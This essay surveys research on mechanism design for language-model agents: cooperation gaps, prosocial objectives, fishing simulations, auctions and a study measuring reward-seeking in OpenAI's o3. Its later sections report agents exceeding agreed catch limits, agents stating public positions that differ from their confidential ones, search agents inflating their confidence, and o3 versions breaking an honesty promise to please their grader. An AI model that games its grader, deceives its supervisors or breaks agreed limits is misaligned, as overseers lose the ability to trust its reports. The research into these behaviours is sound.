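Huang and colleagues model a prosocial agent as maximising *V*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + *λW*, where *u*ᵢ is its own payoff, *W* is the sum of all agents' payoffs and *λ* is how much it cares about that sum. The agent is self-interested when *λ* = 0, and as *λ* grows, the agents come closer to being a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. In the example, an agent that stops working hard gains 1 for its own firm but lowers the total payoff by 3, so it keeps working hard if *λ* is above one third.

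The objective comes from Apt and Schäfer's *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011), which gives formulas for the smallest *λ* that makes the best total outcome an equilibrium. By these formulas, that *λ* is 1 for the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game that Tewolde and colleagues used, and 0.5 for the traveller's dilemma.

No finite *λ* is enough in a Cournot market. At the maximum joint profit, a small increase *d* in one firm's output raises that firm's profit roughly in proportion to *d* but lowers the joint profit only in proportion to *d*². Firms can still come close to the maximum. If two firms have no costs and the price is 1 minus their total output, they earn 89% of the maximum joint profit at *λ* = 0 and 98% at *λ* = 1. But *W* doesn't include customers' welfare, so firms that care about each other in this way behave like a cartel.

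### The cooperation-gap theorem

Huang and colleagues' general argument concerns states of the world that the rules can't distinguish and so must treat alike. They call a group of such states a *cell*. A cell is *incontractible* if no single combination of actions is best in all of its states. For example, a contract that can't distinguish easy projects from difficult ones must set the same hours for both.

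A mechanism's *cooperation gap* is the average difference, across all states, between the highest possible total payoff and the total payoff in the best equilibrium among self-interested agents. The theorem assumes that under every admissible mechanism, there is a positive probability of a state in which no equilibrium achieves the highest possible total payoff. It follows that every admissible mechanism has a positive cooperation gap.

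The proof is short. The best equilibrium falls short of the best outcome in those states and never does better in any other state, so the average shortfall is positive. If the least likely state has probability 0.1 and every outcome other than the best loses at least 2, the average shortfall is at least 0.2. The assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the important question is when it holds. An incontractible cell isn't enough to guarantee it, because agents that know the true state may choose the best actions without any rule.

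Huang and colleagues give two conditions, either of which is enough to ensure that an agent always gains by defecting. In the first, some defection leaves exactly the same evidence as the best behaviour, so any payment is the same in both cases and can't influence the choice. In the second, the evidence differs, but the largest permitted reward or penalty is smaller than the gain from defecting.

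Identical evidence is a strong requirement. The gold-mine owner couldn't see the miner's effort either, but could pay a bonus for a good find. Suppose the software is ready on time with probability 0.8 if both agents work hard and 0.6 if one does the minimum. A bonus of more than 5 to each firm for finishing on time then makes hard work worthwhile, since 0.2 × 5 = 1, the cost of working hard. If one agent's effort changed the probability by only 0.01, the bonus would have to exceed 100. When the evidence is weak, the result therefore depends on how much the designer can pay.

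Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply when contracts are complete or when the designer can make unlimited payments for the right outcome. They consider complete contracts unrealistic. Unlimited payments are unrealistic between firms, but Bergemann and colleagues argue that a large reward in training need not cost money, so a developer may come closer to this exception. The abstract from May 2026 claims only that no "realistic" mechanism can eliminate the loss, and the listing of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* at the machine-learning conference ICML claims only that no "common" one can.

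An older objection comes from Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued in 1999 that parties who can forecast their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate don't need to describe future events, because they can write the contract in terms of payoffs. Huang and colleagues reply that other economists dispute whether parties can make that commitment.

They also prove that a large enough *λ* makes the best outcome an equilibrium if the agents can identify that outcome and none has a private reason to prefer an equally good alternative. Worse equilibria may remain, as they did for the team of investigators that voted by majority when one of them should have decided alone.

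### Experiments with hidden effort

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4o, Grok-4.1-Fast and Gemma-4-31B in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is best only if the other agent also cooperates. In the harder versions, each agent also chose high or low effort, which could not be observed, so no contract could depend on it.

The agents played without a contract, with an unenforced written agreement, or with an agreement that another model turned into a program. The program could change an agent's declared action, fine the agent or transfer points. The prompts included an instruction to maximise the agent's own payoff, an instruction to maximise the group's, or neither. The table gives the percentage of hidden-effort games that ended in the highest possible total, averaged over the five models.

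| Game and instruction | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, no instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, group payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Stag Hunt, own payoff | 15.1 | 16.7 | 32.1 |
| Stag Hunt, no instruction | 28.1 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Stag Hunt, group payoff | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.7 |

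With enforced contracts and hidden effort, selfish agents were more than 60 percentage points behind prosocial ones. Without hidden effort, the difference was 16 points and not statistically significant. This supports the claim that prosociality matters most for behavior that contracts can't cover.

The percentages overstate the loss, however, because any outcome below the maximum counts as a failure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents with enforced contracts earned 63% as many points as prosocial agents without a contract, and in the Stag Hunt they earned 87% as many.

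The gap in the theorem is even smaller. Suppose that, before accounting for effort, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to each agent and mutual defection 0. Under the formula that generated the games, if a contract forces both to cooperate, two hard-working agents get 5 each and two lazy ones get 3 each. If only one works hard, it gets 3.5 and the lazy one gets 6. This last outcome is an equilibrium, because the hard worker would drop to 3 by slacking and the lazy one would drop to 5 by working hard. Its total of 9.5 is 5% below the maximum of 10. Most of the loss among selfish agents therefore came from weak contracts or poor coordination.

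Models given neither instruction reached the best outcome in 88.7% and 94.4% of games with an unenforced agreement, even though the agreement couldn't mention effort. A designer who doesn't tell agents to be selfish may therefore get most of the benefit from a written agreement alone. The example prompt did tell agents to honour their commitment, which may have helped.

### Fishing from a shared lake

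In the other experiment, based on a simulation called GovSim, five agents fished from a lake that held up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month doubled, so the agents could take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fishing ended. In some runs, the growth rate was random. Huang and colleagues ran 900 simulations of up to 12 months, with between zero and five prosocial agents, and let the agents adopt contracts by majority vote.

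Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by 119.6 tons on average and made the lake's fish stock last 4.15 months longer. The share of catches above the sustainable limit fell by 31 percentage points. Unenforced agreements raised the total catch by about 31 tons. Enforced contracts lowered it by 27.7 tons when the growth rate was fixed and had no clear effect when it was random.

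The enforced contracts failed because the agents wrote them badly. At a fixed growth rate, groups of selfish agents survived longer with enforced contracts than without them (8.33 months versus 6.19), but caught a smaller share of what the lake could sustainably provide. One group running on GPT-4o limited each agent to 1.5 tons until the stock recovered to 75. When a contract was provably inefficient, agents renegotiated it in only 12.2% of rounds. A limit of 10 tons each would have been easy to write, so these losses are not evidence that good contracts were impossible.

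Selfish agents still tried to take more than the contract allowed in 28.2% of rounds with enforcement and 38.7% without. In a smaller test, Huang and colleagues gave groups of Grok-4.1-Fast agents the same limit of 3 tons and changed only what they told the agents about enforcement. Agents broke the limit in 84.7% of their decisions when they expected no enforcement and 51.3% when they expected it.

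It is less clear that the prosocial agents cared about one another. They were told that an agent that caught 10 fish while the others caught 40 would get 50 "as reward", whereas the selfish agents were told it would get only 10. So even an agent that wanted only its own reward would have had a reason to protect the lake. The experiment shows that agents fish sustainably when a prompt ties their reward to the group's catch, and a designer could create the same link with a group bonus. Huang and colleagues suggest training prosociality into a model's weights or strengthening an internal feature that represents it, but they didn't test either.

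### Defining and measuring welfare

Somebody also has to define *W*, which is as difficult as writing a complete contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider errors in reward functions routine and largely unavoidable. They cite a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system circled the targets and never finished the race. An agent that maximises a group's total catch could similarly neglect anything the total leaves out. Huang and colleagues add that maximising a sum can be unfair, but in their experiments the best total is also the fair outcome.

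A prosocial agent may also lie about its payoff. Suppose an item is worth 5 to one agent and 6 to another, and the group gives it to whichever agent reports the higher value. If the first agent exaggerates enough to win the item, it gains 5 and lowers the total by 1, so it exaggerates whenever *λ* is below 5. Moderately prosocial agents still need a mechanism that rewards honesty.

### Altruism in congestion games

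Altruism can make the worst equilibrium worse. In an *atomic congestion game*, a finite number of agents choose among resources, such as roads or servers, that become more costly as more agents use them. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, studied games where costs rise linearly. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, restate their result for agents that minimise (1 − *α*) times their own cost plus *α* times the total. In the worst case, the total cost in equilibrium is (5 + 4*α*)/(2 + *α*) times the lowest possible. This ratio is 2.5 for selfish agents (*α* = 0) and 3 for fully altruistic ones (*α* = 1). For the best equilibrium, the upper bound on the ratio falls from 2 to 1.

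Altruistic agents can get stuck in a bad arrangement because leaving it would hurt others. Suppose two agents use an old file format that takes each of them 5 units of work. If both switched to a new format, each would do only 3. If one switched alone, it would do 4 and the other would do 7, because the other would have to convert files. Selfish agents both switch, since switching means less work for each whatever the other does. An agent that minimises total work won't switch alone, because the total would rise from 10 to 11. Two such agents can remain at 5 each unless they arrange to switch together.

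Huang and colleagues reply that congestion games aren't social dilemmas. By their definition, cooperating in a social dilemma raises the total whatever the others do, whereas switching formats raises it only if the other agent switches too. This answers the objection for social dilemmas, but a designer needs to know whether the agents will face one. Huang and colleagues also prove that prosociality never removes an existing efficient equilibrium. In the file-format example, it is still an equilibrium for both agents to use the new format, but altruism adds a bad equilibrium.

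*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) notes that in models of road traffic with very many drivers, inefficiency disappears if all of them consider their effect on others. But Brown shows in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2020) that a mixture of altruistic and selfish traffic can do worse than entirely selfish traffic. On the networks Brown studies, the worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half of the traffic is altruistic and vanishes as the share approaches zero or one. If similar effects occur among AI agents, introducing prosocial ones gradually could make outcomes worse before improving them.

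### The paradox of strategic altruism

Savva and colleagues' result concerns a different kind of altruism, though it sounds like an even stronger objection. They replace the usual equilibrium with a *Berge equilibrium*, in which the other agents do the best they can for each agent. If an agent's own message stays fixed, no combination of messages from the others can produce an outcome that it prefers.

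They ask when a mechanism can *fully implement* a rule, meaning that its equilibrium outcomes in every state are exactly those the rule selects. Their theorem applies when agents may rank the outcomes in any strict order. It states that if a rule is fully implementable in Berge equilibrium and never selects an outcome when all agents prefer the same alternative to it, then the rule must be dictatorial, meaning that one particular agent's favourite always wins.

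One of their examples is Maskin's king-maker rule, in which the first agent names one of the others as king and the king chooses the outcome. Suppose the first agent ranks the options A, C, B, the second A, B, C, and the third B, C, A. The rule should allow A and B, the favourites of the two possible kings.

A mechanism that fully implemented this rule would need one Berge equilibrium with outcome B and another with outcome A. B is the first agent's worst option, so in the equilibrium that produces B, the first agent's message must guarantee B whatever the others send. Otherwise the others could give it something better. For the same reason, the third agent's message must guarantee A in the equilibrium that produces A. If the first and third agents sent these two messages together, the outcome would have to be both B and A, so no such mechanism exists. Maskin's mechanism does implement the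 rule when agents are self-interested and the ordinary equilibrium is used.

Savva and colleagues also prove that self-interested agents can implement every rule that these altruists can and, when there are three or more agents, some rules that the altruists can't. They find an exception to the dictatorship result in one-to-one matching markets where everyone regards remaining single as the worst outcome, and where altruists can therefore implement the set of stable matchings.

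None of this rules out Huang and colleagues' agents. Each chooses what is best by its own objective, and although that objective includes the others' payoffs, the equilibrium is the ordinary one. Savva and colleagues themselves distinguish the two approaches and describe earlier results on altruistic preferences as mostly positive. In one of those studies, greater altruism brought the supply of a public good closer to the efficient level.

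### Exploitation and certification

The most serious practical objection is that selfish agents can exploit prosocial ones. In the two-firm example, when a prosocial agent works with a selfish one, the prosocial agent's firm gets −1 and the other firm gets 4. Firms choosing which kind of agent to use face the original dilemma again, because a selfish agent earns its owner 1 more whatever the other firm uses. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a collapse in their simulations, and that a defector's advantage over the other agents is largest when it is the only one.

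Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that competition may drive deployed agents towards aggressive behaviour. Tewolde and colleagues doubt that simple ways of making models more prosocial will hold up against real incentives and growing capabilities. When several companies run the agents, each company also needs a reason to believe that the others' agents are prosocial.

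Huang and colleagues propose that agents check one another's code for a prosocial objective before they cooperate. A firm could then refuse to start the software project unless the other firm used a certified agent. The contract still couldn't specify effort, but it could require an agent that would choose high effort. A firm that insisted on a selfish agent would lose the project and the 3 it could have earned. But certification is itself a mechanism, and someone other than the agents has to run the checks and make sure firms use the agents they certified.

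A prompt is easy to check, but a firm can replace it afterwards. A disposition in the model's weights is harder to change but also harder to inspect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* calls for research on which agent properties affect the outcomes of their interactions, and on how to measure those properties.

Huang and colleagues have made a start by estimating *λ* from the models' choices in simple games without contracts or special instructions. The estimate for GPT-4o was 4.10, which they treat as a lower bound, while the estimates for the other four models were close to zero. GPT-5.4's was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.36. An agent in the two-firm example works hard only if *λ* is above one third. The interval extends slightly past that, so after 30 test games a certifier still couldn't quite rule out that GPT-5.4 would work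 hard.

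## Do language-model agents respond to rewards?

A scoring rule or a fine works as intended only if agents act on the payoffs it creates. A reward announced in the prompt has an effect only if the model reads the rule, works out which actions earn the reward and takes them. Rewards used to train models or select agents don't require these steps, so a model may ignore a reward in its prompt but still act in ways its training rewarded.

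### Personas against payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested whether a persona can stop agents from following payoffs they can see. Four copies of one model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen, and each chose between two actions without seeing the others' choices. The industrialist, for example, could pollute or produce cleanly. In a "Green Transition" all four chose the environmentally friendly action, and in a "Tragedy of the Commons" none did. Exactly one of these two outcomes was an equilibrium in each of the 53 scenarios, the green one in 41 and the tragedy in 12. In one economic scenario, an embargo on imported green technology made clean production impossible and polluting production seven times as profitable as usual.

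The experiment varied whether agents received a description of their character's motives or only the name of the role, and whether they saw a payoff table for all 16 combinations of actions or only the story. The results table shows how often, in percent, the four choices together formed an equilibrium.

| Model | Tragedy scenarios: personas, payoffs shown | Tragedy scenarios: no personas, payoffs shown | Green scenarios: no personas, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios: no personas, payoffs shown |
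|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | near 0 | 65 | 95.6 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | near 0 | 90 | 96.1 | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 0 | 97.6 | 93.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 98.0 | 50.2 |

Removing the personas made a large difference to the Qwen models, but only when they could also see the payoffs. A rate of 90% requires each agent to play its part nearly all the time, about 97% if their choices are independent. A rate of zero doesn't show that every agent ignored its payoffs, because an activist that always campaigns prevents the tragic equilibrium even if the other three agents follow the table.

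The green scenarios make it doubtful that the Qwen models were calculating their best choices. Showing the payoffs in these scenarios led the agents away from an equilibrium they had usually reached from the story alone. An agent that maximised its payoff and expected the others to choose green would have chosen green too. The models may have misread the 16-row table or expected the others to defect. Or seeing numbers may have pushed them towards actions that looked selfish, which happened to be the equilibrium in the tragedy scenarios.

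Manoranjan and Gaikwad also tried seven wordings of the personas. With the payoffs unchanged, each scenario produced more than two different outcomes on average across these wordings. A mechanism designer would have to count such an effect as part of the agent's payoff. If an activist acts as though campaigning were worth an extra 5 to it, a reward of 3 for staying quiet won't change its choice.

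These models were small, and the tragedy results come from 60 runs per condition. In Malenfant's hazard-checking game, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 followed payoffs much more closely, though Fable 5 usually checked whether or not checking increased its payoff. That experiment varied the payoffs but not the personas, so it doesn't show whether a persona would override payoffs in stronger models.

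### Payoffs that nobody wrote down

An agent can also act as if it had a stake in a discussion when its prompt states no goal. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, two copies of a model spent five rounds debating a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. At each turn, an agent was asked for one statement that the other agent would see and another that was described as confidential. The prompts didn't ask the agents to persuade, agree or maximise anything. In some runs, the prompts gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as past sponsorship or a future grant application.

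The agent's public and confidential positions differed in 2.8% of turns without this added pressure and in 39.9% with it. When the background facts supported the agent's own side, the positions differed in only 0.5% of turns, so extra social detail alone doesn't explain the increase. In the promotion scenario, one agent said confidentially that it had supported the committee in public partly to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it still found the evidence for promotion insufficient.

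The ten models varied widely. Under pressure from a past relationship, the two positions differed in 9.3% of turns for Claude Opus 4.6, 60.0% for GPT-5.4 and 92.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A confidential answer isn't direct evidence of what a model believes, and promising secrecy may itself prompt the model to tell a more dramatic story. Either way, the designer has a problem, because the messages the group uses depend on who will read them.

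If a designer sets the weight on a proper score just high enough to outweigh an agent's known interest in the outcome, the weight may be too low for an agent that also acts as though it gains from pleasing a sponsor. Private reports to a program that computes the decision could remove some of the pressure to please the sponsor. The experiment gives only limited support for this because the confidential answers had no consequences. An agent might still distort a private report if that report could turn the decision against its sponsor.

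### Bargaining and message checking

Agents may also miss a gain that would benefit everyone. Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. One agent valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. An even split of both goods gives each agent a share worth 150 to it, but if each takes all of the good it values more, each share is worth 200. Selfish agents and agents that cared about each other should therefore want the same deal.

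The agents negotiated in free dialogue, with typed messages, or with typed messages and a checking program. The checker returned any message that broke a rule, such as an offer after the deadline. If an offer was worse for the sender than its previous one, the checker delivered it but flagged it as a possible mistake. The table gives the average total value of completed deals as a percentage of the maximum, with standard deviations in brackets.

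| Model | Free dialogue | Typed messages | Typed and checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 (10.2) | 75.8 (15.2) | 78.2 (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1 (9.3) | 83.5 (6.6) | 82.8 (5.8) |

In free dialogue, both models did about as well as an even split, which achieves 75%. The prompt asked only for a division that both agents found acceptable, which may have encouraged them to settle for an even split. Checking made the results more consistent, especially for the smaller model, but had little effect on the average. Rejecting illegal offers doesn't make an agent look for a better legal one. When Albayaydh and Zhao asked three agents to agree on a division of five jobs, only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded.

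In the auction, Llama 4 Scout always bid its exact value of 90, while Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 3.3% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bids ranged from 75 to 100. The next bidder valued the item at 65, so against an honest rival, every bid in that range would win at a price of 65 and gain 25. The inexact bids cost Llama 3.1 8B nothing, so they are weak evidence that it ignored its payoff. Its bids would matter more if the rivals' values varied.

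### Sealed bids and rising prices

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran auctions in which three copies of a model bid for an item, with values drawn at random from $0 to $49. In the sealed-bid second-price auction, all four main models bid too low on average, even though bidding their true value was a dominant strategy.

One possible reason is that the advantage of honesty is hard to see. In 2017, the economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, under which a mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if, whenever an agent could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of continuing with it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

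A sealed-bid second-price auction doesn't meet this standard. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. Her worst outcome from bidding 10 is to gain nothing, which is worse than her best outcome from bidding 8, a gain of 10 when her rivals bid zero. To see that bidding 10 is still better, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

An *ascending clock auction* leads to the same winner and nearly the same price, but bidders face simpler choices. The price rises in small steps, and at each step bidders stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. If a bidder values the item at 10 and the price is 6, leaving gives her 0, while staying with a plan to leave at 10 can't give her less than 0. Once the price reaches 10, staying can't give her more than 0, so she can make each choice without thinking about what her rivals will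 do.

The table gives the average difference between bid and value in the experiment, in dollars.

| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The clock didn't show when rivals left, so the improvement didn't come from extra information about them. Obvious strategy-proofness may not explain all of it either. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) discusses an auction in which people still submit sealed bids but see a clock on the screen. The display alone removes about half the gap in errors between sealed-bid auctions and clock auctions where bidders see their rivals leave.

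Changing an agent's incentives can have little effect on its behavior, as GPT-4o's sealed bids show. With three bidders and equally likely values, the best bid is two thirds of one's value if the winner pays the highest bid, the full value if she pays the second-highest, and twice the value if she pays the third-highest. The first and last of these assume that the rivals also bid optimally. GPT-4o bid on average 0.82, 0.88 and 0.88 of its value, respectively. Under all three rules, it usually planned to bid slightly below its value, which makes sense only when the winner pays her own bid.

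A better explanation of the rules reduced such errors. Zhu and colleagues added a description of the two possible results, winning and paying the second-highest bid or losing and paying nothing, and a note that a bidder's own bid doesn't set the price. The average size of the error fell from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter statement of the same point reduced it to $1.95. Both improvements narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for all 20 wordings in the study. Asking the models to predict their rivals' behaviour increased the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Giving them a cautious persona increased it from $3.20 to $4.71, even though an honest bid is best whatever a bidder's attitude to risk.

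The models' written plans were a poor guide to whether their bids had improved. None of the 600 plans that followed the short statement repeated its point about safety, yet the bids got better. When another prompt asked the models to consider the worst case, the share of plans that mentioned one rose from 2% to 43%, but the bids did not detectably improve. A designer who wants to know whether agents have understood an incentive should therefore look at what they do.

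A simpler format doesn't guarantee correct answers. Zhu and colleagues also had models play students who rank four schools. An honest ranking is always best under the procedure they used, because a rejection from one school doesn't hurt a student's chances at the next. The models put 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order, and a sentence saying that rejections were harmless cut this to 0.2%. In an obviously strategy-proof version, the models instead answered mostly yes-or-no questions about which school their student liked most. Gemini and GPT-4o made no errors, but Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 errors in 194 decisions.

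### Stronger models as bidders

Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had an average error of only $0.03 in the standard sealed-bid auction. When the researchers described the same rule differently, calling the payment a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. It often worked out the correct bid for a different auction, in which the winner pays her own bid. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

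GPT-5 mini also adjusted to the payment rule in a way that GPT-4o didn't. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared bids with the theoretical optimum in several kinds of auction. When each bidder knew its own value, GPT-5 mini's average error was 0.2% of the typical optimal bid in second-price auctions and 0.08% in first-price ones. GPT-4o's errors were 8.7% and 27.6%. In a clock auction, GPT-5 mini stated the best strategy at the start but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so the researchers recorded no bids. A designer could let such a model submit its exit price once instead.

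GPT-5 mini did much worse in common-value auctions, where each bidder has only a noisy estimate of what the item is worth. The winner has usually overestimated the value, so a bidder that ignores this will overpay (the *winner's curse*). Shah and colleagues measured deviations of 15% under second-price rules and 30% under first-price rules, with 30 bids each. Groups that investigate a shared question resemble this setting more than one where every agent knows its own value.

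Language models also have difficulty in markets without a dominant strategy. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human traders in classic double-auction experiments with language models. Prices approached equilibrium more slowly than in human markets, or not at all, and the goods were less likely to go to the traders who valued them most.

These results favour dominant-strategy mechanisms over those that are only Bayesian incentive-compatible, because recent models usually understand the rules but are less reliable at working out what other bidders know. Even when the mechanism has a dominant strategy, a designer should test several descriptions of the rules on the model that will use them.

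### Training agents to contribute

If announced rewards are unreliable, a designer can build the reward into training. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, do this for agents that work on a question one after another. Each sees either the previous answer or all earlier answers, and the last agent's answer becomes the group's. The method, MAC-SPGG, treats the quality of that answer as a public good, which everyone benefits from regardless of who did the work. Agent *i* receives

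*R*ᵢ = −*ℓ*ᵢ + (*ρ*/*n*)*C* − *P*·1(*C* < *B*) + *γ*(*c*ᵢ/*B*)*C*.

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the cost of the agent's work, *C* is the score of the final answer, and *ρ*/*n* is the agent's share of the benefit. If the final score falls below a threshold *B*, every agent receives a penalty *P*. The last term is a bonus that depends on the final score and, for a given final answer, is proportional to the score *c*ᵢ of the agent's own answer.

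Liang and colleagues prove that, if *ρ*, *γ* and *P* are large enough, this game has a unique *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is a best response whatever the earlier agents have done. In this equilibrium, every agent contributes and the final answer reaches the threshold.

This result follows partly from the assumptions. Liang and colleagues assume that a language model always returns some answer, so every agent's score is positive from the start. They also require an agent's share of any improvement in the final answer to exceed the highest marginal cost of producing it. In the public goods game of Tewolde and colleagues, contributing 1 returns only 0.5 to the contributor, so selfish agents hold back. The theorem would require a return above 1, at which a selfish agent would already gain by contributing. The bonus still matters for agents early in the chain,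 whose work affects the final score only through how later agents use it.

In the experiments, each agent had a policy that chose settings for its model's text generation, and reinforcement learning adjusted that policy. The main group combined SmolLM2 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The table compares accuracy in percent without and with the mechanism on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

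| Group | Each agent sees | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous answer | 72 → 78 | 79 → 93 |
| Three different models | All earlier answers | 71 → 72 | 77 → 96 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | Previous answer | 71 → 78 | 77 → 94 |
| Three copies of Qwen3-8B | All earlier answers | 68 → 80 | 74 → 95 |

The gains on GSM8K are large partly because the chains without the mechanism did much worse than a single agent. One Qwen3-8B with a few worked examples in its prompt scored 92%, and the chains with the mechanism did slightly better. The mixed group in its standard order, with each agent seeing the previous answer, scored 95% on GSM8K, compared with 84% for majority voting and 86% for multi-agent debate. On MMLU, it scored 75%, compared with 67% for the single model, 71% for majority voting and 66% for debate.

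The comparison removes the whole mechanism, so it doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. A group trained only on the score of the final answer would be a better control. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the agents reached the equilibrium in the theorem. Rewarding effort can't make up for a lack of ability either, and when the smallest model spoke last, accuracy on MMLU fell to between 44% and 56%, depending on the order of the others and what each agent could see.

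### Selection without calculation

The agents in *Economy of Minds* (2026) don't adjust their bids to rewards. Each is a language model with a prompt, a fixed bid and some wealth. Agents compete to perform the next step of a task, and the winner earns any immediate reward plus a payment from the agent that takes over next. Agents that run out of wealth leave, and new ones arrive.

Suppose performing a certain step earns an agent 4 on average. An agent that bids 5 loses an average of 1 per win, so if it starts with 20, it goes bankrupt after about 20 wins. An agent that bids 3 gains an average of 1 per win and survives, but a newcomer can outbid it at 3.5 and still make a profit. The paper's first theorem makes this argument precise. If the same situation keeps recurring and average payoffs don't change, selection pushes the winning bids towards what the best specialist can expect to earn,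 without any agent having to estimate that value.

This kind of guarantee assumes long repetition in a stable environment rather than rational agents, so it helps little with a question that a group will discuss only once. Selection also favours whatever earns money, so an agent that impresses a careless judge survives as easily as one that is right. The search agents of Zhou and colleagues, which inflated their confidence to win places, would do well in such a market unless somebody checked their answers.

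Auctions can still be an economical way to assign work. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), specialised agents with access to different documents competed to contribute, and a sales agent wrote the final answer. All ran on the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Together they closed 82% of the accuracy gap between a single Flash-Lite agent and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about a tenth of Pro's cost. This is evidence that the auctions assigned work to useful agents, which could happen even if none of the agents understood the incentives.

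### Models that learn what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning may be making models more like the payoff-maximisers of economic theory. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies *reward-seeking*, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs, for example in training. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour, a model whose goal is a high score behaves the same way as one whose goal is to help its users.

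Announcing a conflict in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise the test and choose whatever it thinks the evaluator wants to see. Højmark and colleagues instead changed what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, while the other copy's stated the reverse. The styles were equally good, such as single and double quotation marks. If each copy adopts the style it associates with the grader, the model is reward-seeking. To check the method, they applied it to three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

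They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on coding style, while their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little. In another test, a model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so.

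| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests also shifted further towards the grader's preference than the original did, by an average of 86 points compared with 33. These results are for coding tasks and unreleased versions of o3, and the strength of the trend varied by task.

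A proper scoring rule should influence a reward-seeking agent more than one that follows a persona, provided the reward-seeking agent treats the mechanism's score as the reward it is seeking. If it believes that its real grader rewards finished tasks, offering it points for honesty may have little effect.

Mistakes in the reward also do more harm when agents seek reward. In the two-type example of Bergemann and colleagues, a payment for agreement gives an agent that sees L a reason to report H. An agent that ignores payoffs might report L anyway, and the faulty rule would do no harm, but a reward-seeking agent would report H, hiding the one signal that settles the question. An earlier model's good behavior under a reward therefore doesn't show that the reward is safe. On the same task, the late version of o3 kept its promise either 91% or 13% of the time, depending only on what it had learned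 about its grader from the invented documents.

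## Does discussion add anything to a vote?

Most groups of agents end a discussion with a vote, but they could also have voted at the start. The discussion takes most of the computation. Five agents that answer once and vote produce five answers, while two rounds of debate bring the total to fifteen, and every agent has to read earlier answers before it writes a new one. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the group is right more often after discussion than it would have been by voting on its first answers.

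### The jury theorem and strategic voters

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how often a majority is right. Suppose three voters choose between two answers, and each is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right with probability 0.784. With eleven such voters that probability is 0.922, and it approaches 1 as the group grows.

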